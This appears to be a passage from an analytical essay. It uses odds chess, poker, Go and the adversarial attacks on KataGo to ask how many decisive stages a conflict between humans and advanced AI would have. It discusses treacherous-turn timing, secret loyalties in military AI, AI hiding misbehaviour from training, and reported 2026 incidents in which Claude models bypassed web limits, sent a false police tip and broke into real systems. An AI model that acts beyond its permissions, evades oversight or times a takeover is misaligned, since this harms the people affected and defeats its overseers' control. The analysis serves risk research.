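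| January 2025 | Knight | 60 + 30 | Joel Benjamin | 44% of 8 |
| November 2024 – January 2025 | Queen | 1 + 0 | Online players rated over 3000 | 81% of 446 |
| February – December 2025 | Rook | mostly 3 + 2 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 75% of 59 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 90 + 30 | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 71% of 31 |
| March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 + 1 | Jeffery Xiong | 41% of 34 |

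Navara and Liang are grandmasters with almost identical ratings. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the main difference between their matches was that Leela played Liang, but not Navara, with a network trained for odds. Kaufman reports in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that Benjamin, a former United States champion, won his slower match with two wins, one loss and five draws. Soon afterwards Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, scored half a point in nine fast games at knight odds.

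Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports the most recent results. Leela started without its queen, and its opponent started without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move. Only Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize, and even he lost more games than he won on his first day.

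A person therefore needs far more skill to beat Leela than to beat Stockfish at the same handicap. A survey in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* found that players needed a blitz rating of about 2767 on the website Lichess to score 50% at queen odds when Leela moved first, in games of three minutes plus two seconds per move. titotal's blitz rating there was 1200. His games may have been slower, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. His experiment measured how well an ordinary chess program plays without a queen, and a program trained for the task plays much better.

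Results from casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning often stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing carry on. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual. The Jerusalem event gives better evidence, because the players had plenty of time and could win prize money.

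### More time and more moves

Extra thinking time helps the human in these games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing at rook odds, performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games and 2321 in slow ones. Leela still moved at blitz speed in the slow games in Jerusalem, so only the humans used the extra time. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a human needs a rating of about 2400 to play Leela evenly at rook odds, and 2600 at knight odds.

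Extra moves have the opposite effect, because each one is another chance to make a mistake. In the queen-for-knight games, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Suppose a person with a winning position has a 1% chance of making a decisive mistake on each move.

| Chance of a decisive mistake per move | No such mistake in 70 moves | No such mistake in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24% | 45% |
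| 1% | 49% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 70% | 82% |

The same calculation applies to an attack with many required steps. More time lowers the chance of a mistake on each move, and exchanging pieces can reduce both that chance and the number of difficult moves left. Leela's odds networks are good at keeping the game complicated. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves.

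In the Jerusalem games, a human could make only a few mistakes and still win. The website's accuracy score measures how closely a player's moves match the computer's choices. Everyone who won at rook odds scored at least 97%, while some of the losers scored 90–92%. A typical loss came from several mistakes. One serious error made the position close, and the human's smaller errors then let Leela win.

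A large enough handicap makes the weaker player's decisions easy. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, but beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Once Leela had lost some of its remaining pieces, it had so few possible moves that the commenter could consider each one.

### Does gambler's ruin fit?

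Odds chess partly resembles gambler's ruin with unequal stakes, because the machine has an edge on each decision but starts with the smaller stake. A contributor to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* points out that a person who loses a piece at queen odds still has a large lead, while one who loses a piece at rook odds has only a small advantage left against a superhuman opponent. A larger lead lets the human survive more mistakes, as a larger stake lets a gambler survive more losses.

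The model fails badly if we treat all of a side's material as its stake. Suppose each side is ruined when it loses 39 points, and titotal has a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning when the stakes are equal. Removing Stockfish's queen reduces its stake to 30. The ruin formula then gives titotal about a 1 in 50,000 chance, but he won nine games in ten.

A chess player's real stake is much smaller than 39 points, because a player who is a few points behind a competent opponent has usually already lost. At queen odds the human has a won position from the first move and only has to keep it. The formula also assumes that the machine's edge stays constant, but it shrinks as pieces leave the board. The error table above describes queen odds better than the ruin model does. The ruin model is more useful for smaller handicaps, where the machine needs to win back only a few points.

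### Libratus and 120,000 hands of poker

In January 2017 four professionals played a program called Libratus at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. The Gradient's *Libratus* gives the winning margin as 14.7 big blinds (the larger of two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, which comes to about 17,600 big blinds in total. Libratus beat each of the four individually, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where its developers worked.

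The match had to be long because luck dominates a single hand. The result had a statistical significance of 99.98%, which puts the margin about 3.5 standard deviations above zero. We can estimate from this that the standard deviation for one hand was about 14 big blinds, roughly 100 times Libratus's average gain per hand. Its advantage over one hand was therefore equivalent to winning an even-money bet about 50.5% of the time.

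With that advantage, Libratus would have been behind about 46% of the time after 100 hands, 37% after 1,000 and 15% after 10,000. About 25,000 hands would have given it a 95% chance of being ahead, but the organisers could not know beforehand how large its advantage would be. With an advantage a third as large, Libratus would have been behind 12% of the time even after 120,000 hands. An earlier program from the same university, Claudico, had lost to professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015 by a margin too small to rule out luck at the usual 95% standard. The organisers therefore added 40,000 hands for the 2017 match.

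The players started every hand with the same number of chips, so nobody could go broke, and the match was a total of results over many hands rather than a case of gambler's ruin. Its length could have helped the professionals if they had found a weakness and kept using it. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes a part of the program designed to prevent this, which used the professionals' actual bets to find gaps in the program's strategy and calculated better responses to those bets. A longer match therefore gave both sides more to learn from.

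Libratus is now history. In 2019 its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker, in which each player faces several opponents at once.

### AlphaGo's one loss

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Lee won the fourth game, after he had already lost the match. AlphaGo had given his 78th move in that game a very low probability, and after he played it, the program evaluated the position wrongly and made several poor moves.

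Five games are too few to measure AlphaGo's advantage over Lee. If they had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have won at least four of the five games 19% of the time. If Lee had a 20% chance of winning each game, he would have won a best-of-five match 6% of the time.

Later results were much clearer. Around the start of 2017, an improved AlphaGo played 60 fast online games against leading professionals without a loss. If the professionals had a 5% chance of winning each game, they would have had about a 95% chance of winning at least one. The program then beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017.

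Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that ELF OpenGo, a freely available Go program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, which is also freely available, beat ELF OpenGo and has since become much stronger. A human has almost no chance against KataGo in ordinary play.

### A hidden flaw in KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for a way to beat KataGo without being better at Go. They trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo would respond to any position. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

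The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked that method and trained a new adversary, which lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. This works because KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

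People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online, without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never faced.

Attempts to repair the flaw have had limited success. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeatedly training against new adversaries, and using a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the original attack.

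The flaw undermines the usual assumption that a rating describes a player's chances against everyone. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs and amateurs beat the adversary, but the adversary beats KataGo. A longer match would also make KataGo safer if its edge were steady, but can make it less safe if the opponent may discover a flaw and use it again.

Suppose a challenger loses every game until it discovers such a flaw, has a 1% chance of discovering one after each game, and wins 95% of games once it has. The challenger wins about 5% of best-of-11 matches, 38% of best-of-101 matches and 99% of best-of-1,001 matches. These figures assume that the stronger side never adapts. The copy of KataGo in the experiments stayed the same from game to game, whereas Libratus updated its strategy during its match. A stronger side that noticed the trick could also stop playing or change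 its approach.

### How far do the games carry over?

The rules of chess fix what each side can do. A player can promote a pawn, but cannot build a factory, recruit more pieces or invent a new one. In war, the side that produces more can replace its losses, as the Soviet Union did after 1941. titotal thinks new technology and the much wider choice of strategies would favour the more intelligent side. He also thinks the gap in resources could be far larger than a queen, especially if people discovered a hostile AI while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. We therefore cannot infer from his games what real-world advantage would be equivalent to a queen.

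Players in chess and Go can also see the whole board, so a person with an extra queen in chess knows that they are ahead and can simplify the game. In a real conflict, that person might not know what the other side has, or even that a conflict has started. Libratus won at poker despite the hidden cards, so hidden information does not by itself protect the weaker player. But poker players know exactly which cards are in the deck and which bets are allowed, while generals and governments rarely have such a complete list of what the other side might have or do.

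None of these matches allowed alliances. Brown and Sandholm explain that two-player poker prevents opponents from working together, which makes it easier to tell who played better. Outside games, bystanders can decide the result by joining the weaker side, as they did in the coalitions against Napoleon, or by joining the apparent winner, as soldiers do in a coup. People could also get help from other machines, but in these matches they had to play alone.

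The players could also practise many times, and losing did them little harm. titotal lost dozens of games at rook odds before he won one, and the volunteers behind Leela could generate hundreds of thousands of practice games against programs that imitated human players. KataGo's adversary trained against a copy of KataGo itself. Neither side in a war can rehearse against the real enemy that many times, so both would probably know less about the other's mistakes than Leela or KataGo's adversary did. Military exercises and simulations help only as far as they predict how the enemy will behave.

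## Would a conflict between humans and advanced AI have many stages or few?

A conflict between people and AI, unlike a chess game, would have no fixed rules, so forecasters have to guess how many decisive events it would contain. Their guesses differ mainly because they make different assumptions about who would choose when the conflict starts, whether a failed attempt could be repeated, whether AIs would act together and how fast their abilities would change.

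The length of a conflict is again a poor guide to how many stages it has. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which are abrupt, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event makes it collapse. An accumulative catastrophe could take decades and still end in a single event. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment of human history. We can infer little from that definition about how events would unfold, because a historian could pick one moment in almost any long decline and call it decisive.

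The number of events also depends on what counts as losing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence. They describe one route to catastrophe as six transitions, from the first dangerous process to the failure of any recovery, and point out that each needs its own argument. If each transition had a 50% chance and they were independent, all six would happen 1.6% of the time. They give no such probability, and they warn that failures may be correlated if important institutions rely on the same AI models. An AI that already controlled the world's armies could also take its time over the later steps. Most people who write about AI takeover therefore treat the loss of control as the decisive event, whatever happens afterwards.

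### One decisive move

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. In his account, this depends largely on how quickly AI goes from human ability to far beyond it. If that takes a few days, a project with a six-month lead finishes before its rivals begin. If it takes decades, rivals have time to catch up and several powers probably coexist.

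Bostrom also describes a "treacherous turn". An AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because they could shut it down or retrain it. It turns on them only when it is strong enough to win. The first hostile act that people see may therefore settle the conflict.

An AI that can attempt a takeover only once has to decide when to act, like a government with a secret weapon that works only once. Suppose it has a 10% chance of succeeding now and would have a 50% chance in a year. Waiting is better if it has more than a 20% chance of still being able to act by then. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it within months might therefore strike early, even at poor odds.

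A conflict decided by a single event can still be one-sided. For a given advantage, fewer events leave more to chance, but an AI that can choose when to act can wait until its advantage is large. If it waits until it has a 99% chance of winning, humans have a 1% chance of an upset. If it has to act when its chance is only 10%, it is the underdog and does better in a short conflict than in a long one.

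Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the decisive event would happen in the laboratory. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that people must make a dangerously capable AI safe on the "first critical try". Scientists usually get unlimited retries, but if this attempt failed, nobody would be left to make another. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but cannot reach once it is in space.

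Their argument depends on a large difference between the AIs that people can safely test and the first AI that could defeat humans. If each new AI were only slightly more capable than the last, people would get many tries under similar conditions, and most of what they learned from one AI would carry over to the next one. Much less would carry over if an AI could tell when people were testing it and behaved differently at other times.

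Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument with a story of many steps, in which an AI copies itself out of its developer's control, gathers money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered virus. An attack that needs so many steps would normally favour the defender, but much less so if nobody recognises the early steps as part of an attack, because the AI can then repeat any that fail.

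### Would weaker AIs fail first?

Some people hope that weaker AIs would try to seize power first and fail, giving everyone else a warning. Suppose five generations of AI each make one attempt, and their chances of success are 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%. Whether any of them succeeds depends mostly on what people do after a failure.

| After each failed attempt | Chance that some AI takes over |
|---|---|
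| Nothing changes | 96% |
| People have an even chance of preventing all later attempts | 15% |
| People always prevent all later attempts | 1% |

If the first four generations do nothing and only the fifth tries, the chance is 90%. Early attempts therefore greatly help people who respond well to them, and an AI that understood this would have a reason to wait. The hope for warnings depends on AIs that misjudge their chances, cannot wait, or do not care what happens to later AIs with different goals.

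People's response to one attempt could also hide the next. If developers train a model until its visible misbehaviour stops, they may have taught it to behave better or to hide its misbehaviour better. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, because this could teach them to hide what they are really thinking. It found that a fraction of its training runs had included such training by accident.

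### Coups carried out with AI

People could also use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this. If AI systems and robots did the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Davidson and his co-authors are concerned about three routes to a coup. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the army later uses. A small group could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan the coup, hack opponents and develop weapons.

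A secret loyalty trained into an AI model would greatly reduce the number of decisive events. If 101 army units run on copies of one model, whoever controls its training has in effect made the same decision for all of them. No commander has to guess what the others will do, and a broadcast from the president will not change which side the units take.

The decisive events might then be the inspections before the army starts using the model. If a secret loyalty has a 70% chance of passing each of five independent inspections, it has a 17% chance of passing them all. If all five use the same method, and that method cannot detect 70% of such loyalties, the chance is 70%. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits for secret loyalties, AI systems that refuse to break the law, and wider access to the most capable models. Buying military AI from several unrelated developers would also help, because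 some of the failures would then be independent.

A coup is a form of bold play because it is decided by one event, and AI could improve the plotters' odds in that event. This forecast concerns armies that depend much more on AI than past armies did, so the historical success rate of about one half is weak evidence about it.

### The difficulty of a nuclear first strike

A country far ahead in AI would still have to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that AI could not easily remove this obstacle. To do so, the country would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down almost everything launched in reply.

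Submarines are probably the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is vast and noisy, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker must therefore win every round. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To have a 99% chance overall, it needs a 99.9% chance against each one.

This assumes the ten events are independent. A new way of detecting submarines might work against every submarine, and a cyberattack might prevent them all from receiving orders. Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard hacking as perhaps the most plausible way to disable a nuclear response. A method like this would turn ten decisive events into one and give the attacker much better odds if it was reliable.

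However, an attacker couldn't test the method on its real target, so its leaders would have to risk their country on an estimate. The defender could also use decoys, move its launchers more often or play recordings of submarines underwater. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened countries adapt. He adds that rivals might not notice a sudden improvement in analysing existing intelligence, so they wouldn't know they needed to adapt.

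The argument applies best to conflicts between states. Plotters who take over a nuclear-armed state from within do not have to destroy its weapons. A hostile AI with no cities or citizens might fear retaliation less than a government would, although it would still need electricity and computers. Nuclear weapons therefore make one short route to world domination much harder but leave others open.

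### Gradual loss of control

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a catastrophe would begin with one powerful AI taking its creators by surprise. In *What failure looks like* he describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" caused by AI that is good at pursuing whatever people can measure. For example, police can measure reported crime more easily than safety, so AI might reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. In this scenario, the gap between what AI pursues and what people want grows as AI takes over more decisions, and people become less able to correct it.

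Christiano also expects that training could produce AI systems that seek influence, which could cause sudden breakdowns. Many automated systems might fail together during a war or some other crisis, when people could no longer manage without them. His account combines a long decline with a short and possibly decisive end.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without a hostile AI or a coordinated attack. Companies and governments now have to give some weight to people's interests because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles at lower cost, institutions would have less reason to serve people. Thousands of separate decisions to use AI could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if each decision seemed sensible.

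This is a very long contest, so it favours whoever has the lasting edge. If AI is slightly better or cheaper at most tasks, people are unlikely to keep their influence through luck. The events are also far from independent, because people who have lost influence over the economy are less able to defend their influence over politics. Early losses therefore make later ones more likely, as in the urn model.

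The two sides may also be hard to tell apart. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business but their work reflects human values less well, human influence may shrink even though every winning team includes people. Such losses could also be hard to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armies may notice a gradual loss of human control only after they have given up their authority.

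Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios leave out resistance. The scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline in human influence but none that slows it. People who lose their jobs or political power may organise, pass laws or revolt, and the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause abrupt social change before it exists. A slow decline in influence might therefore lead to a few large political conflicts. Jedlička's evidence is mostly historical analogies, which show that people often resist new technology but not that they would succeed this time.

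Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario has a mixed structure, in which many small events change the odds of a few large ones. Suppose society has a 10% chance of a serious shock each year. In the first year, a shock has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse, and that chance rises by one percentage point a year as AI weakens institutions. The chance of collapse within 30 years is about 37%. If people stop the decline after ten years, so that each later shock has a 10% chance of causing collapse, the 30-year chance falls to about 23%. Most chances to prevent the catastrophe come before the event that causes it, and none looks decisive at the time.

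### People with AI tools of their own

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman distinguish AI that pursues plans lasting years from AI that does short tasks people can check, such as writing software. They think the real contest would be between a long-term AI and people with short-term AI tools, so it is a mistake to picture humans fighting unaided.

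They expect greater intelligence to bring diminishing returns in long-term strategy, because the world is chaotic. If small errors in a forecast doubled every week, an AI with measurements 1,000 times as precise as ours could forecast only about ten weeks further ahead. Beyond that, elaborate plans would be little better than a sensible rule of thumb.

They cite as evidence the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, yet the company heads earned three times as much. This suggests that running a large company takes more than the skills these tests measure. The comparison is much weaker evidence about an AI whose abilities are far outside the human range.

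If Barak and Edelman are right, a conflict would have many stages and neither side would have much of an edge in planning them. The side with more computers, factories and allies would probably win, which at first would be humanity. But an AI could avoid the need for long-term forecasting by making the conflict short. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be good at hacking, among other skills, and an AI wouldn't have to forecast the following year to carry out a cyberattack that lasts an hour. They reply that people could use AI to write software with mathematically proven security.

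That defence requires tools people can trust. If the defenders' AI comes from the same model as the attacker, or from similar training, it may have the same blind spots or even take the attacker's side. The nine language models in Kohli's study counted as only about two independent judges. A thousand AI guards could similarly amount to a handful of independent ones.

Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding good results, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. This weakens their claim that AI would develop mainly as a set of short-term tools, but it doesn't affect their argument about chaos.

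### Bargaining and war

Two sides with conflicting goals may not fight at all. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model in which two sides either divide some resources or fight for all of them, and fighting destroys some of the resources. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each expects to get 40% of the original total from war. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gives each side more than 40%.

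The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about the odds. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and people think their own chance is 60%, the AI wants at least 56% and people want at least 48%. Those add up to 104%, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war like this before.

A rapid change in power can cause war even if both sides agree about the odds. Suppose people and an AI divide the same amount of resources every year for ten years, a war would destroy a fifth of those resources, and people's chance of winning will fall from 60% to 20% after the first year. If people fight at once, they expect 48% of the total, or 4.8 years' worth. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 64% of each later year's resources, because it could expect that much from war. Even if people get everything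 in the first year, they can expect at most 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24 years' worth. They therefore do better by attacking at once, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

If people's chance of winning fell only to 30%, a deal would still be possible. Goldstein cites earlier work showing that when power changes gradually, the two sides can often adjust their bargain as they go. So the speed of AI progress affects both whether a war starts and how many stages it has. Slow progress allows many rounds of bargaining, while a sudden jump gives one side a strong reason to force an outcome at once.

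A war between humans and AI could be limited or total. In Goldstein's example, both sides do best if both limit their attacks, but a side that does so alone gets nothing. Given his payoffs, a side should limit its attacks only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often respected obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the ban on using nuclear weapons. AI may have no territory or civilians, so there may be fewer boundaries that both sides have a reason to respect.

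Goldstein also considers civil wars and guerrilla campaigns, in which poorly coordinated AIs could keep fighting after many defeats. Such conflicts would have many decisive events. But he limits his analysis to AIs about as powerful as humanity, because a vastly stronger AI would have little need to bargain. His model therefore describes what a conflict between near-equals might look like, but we can't use it to predict whether the two sides will ever be nearly equal.

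### The incidents of 2026

AI models took several unauthorised actions on real computer systems in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

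On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

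Other cases were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in simulations without internet access, but an error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs of a separate test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access.

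None of these was a known attempt to seize power. In its preliminary findings on the hacking incidents, Anthropic blamed the AI's willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task and its tendency to explain away signs that the targets were real. So the incidents are not the failed takeovers that some people hope will serve as a warning, but they show that AI can misbehave in ways its developers did not intend before it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

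They also give some idea how quickly developers notice such failures. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four break-ins, which happened in January and was found only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Records like these are useful if a conflict has many stages, because people can learn from each failure and prepare for the next. If a single break-in decided the conflict, finding it seven months later would not help.

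Anthropic responded by pausing some tests and training, adding monitors that can stop a model during a test, and then resuming most of the work. Viewed as part of a series of attacks and defences, the failures probably made similar ones less likely but did not end the series. Misbehaviour that appears in nine of 43 runs is easy to find by testing, but an AI that misbehaved only when it expected to win might pass every test.

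For this reason, the incidents barely help us choose between the theories. Bostrom's account allows for both careless AIs that get caught and a patient one that doesn't, and the incidents also fit the view that AI will give many warnings. Suppose the incidents were 90% likely if a conflict would have many stages and 80% likely if it would have few. Someone who initially put the chance of many stages at 50% should then raise it to only 53%. A failed attempt by an AI to gain lasting control would be much stronger evidence, especially if it showed whether other AIs would join in and whether people could prevent the next attempt.
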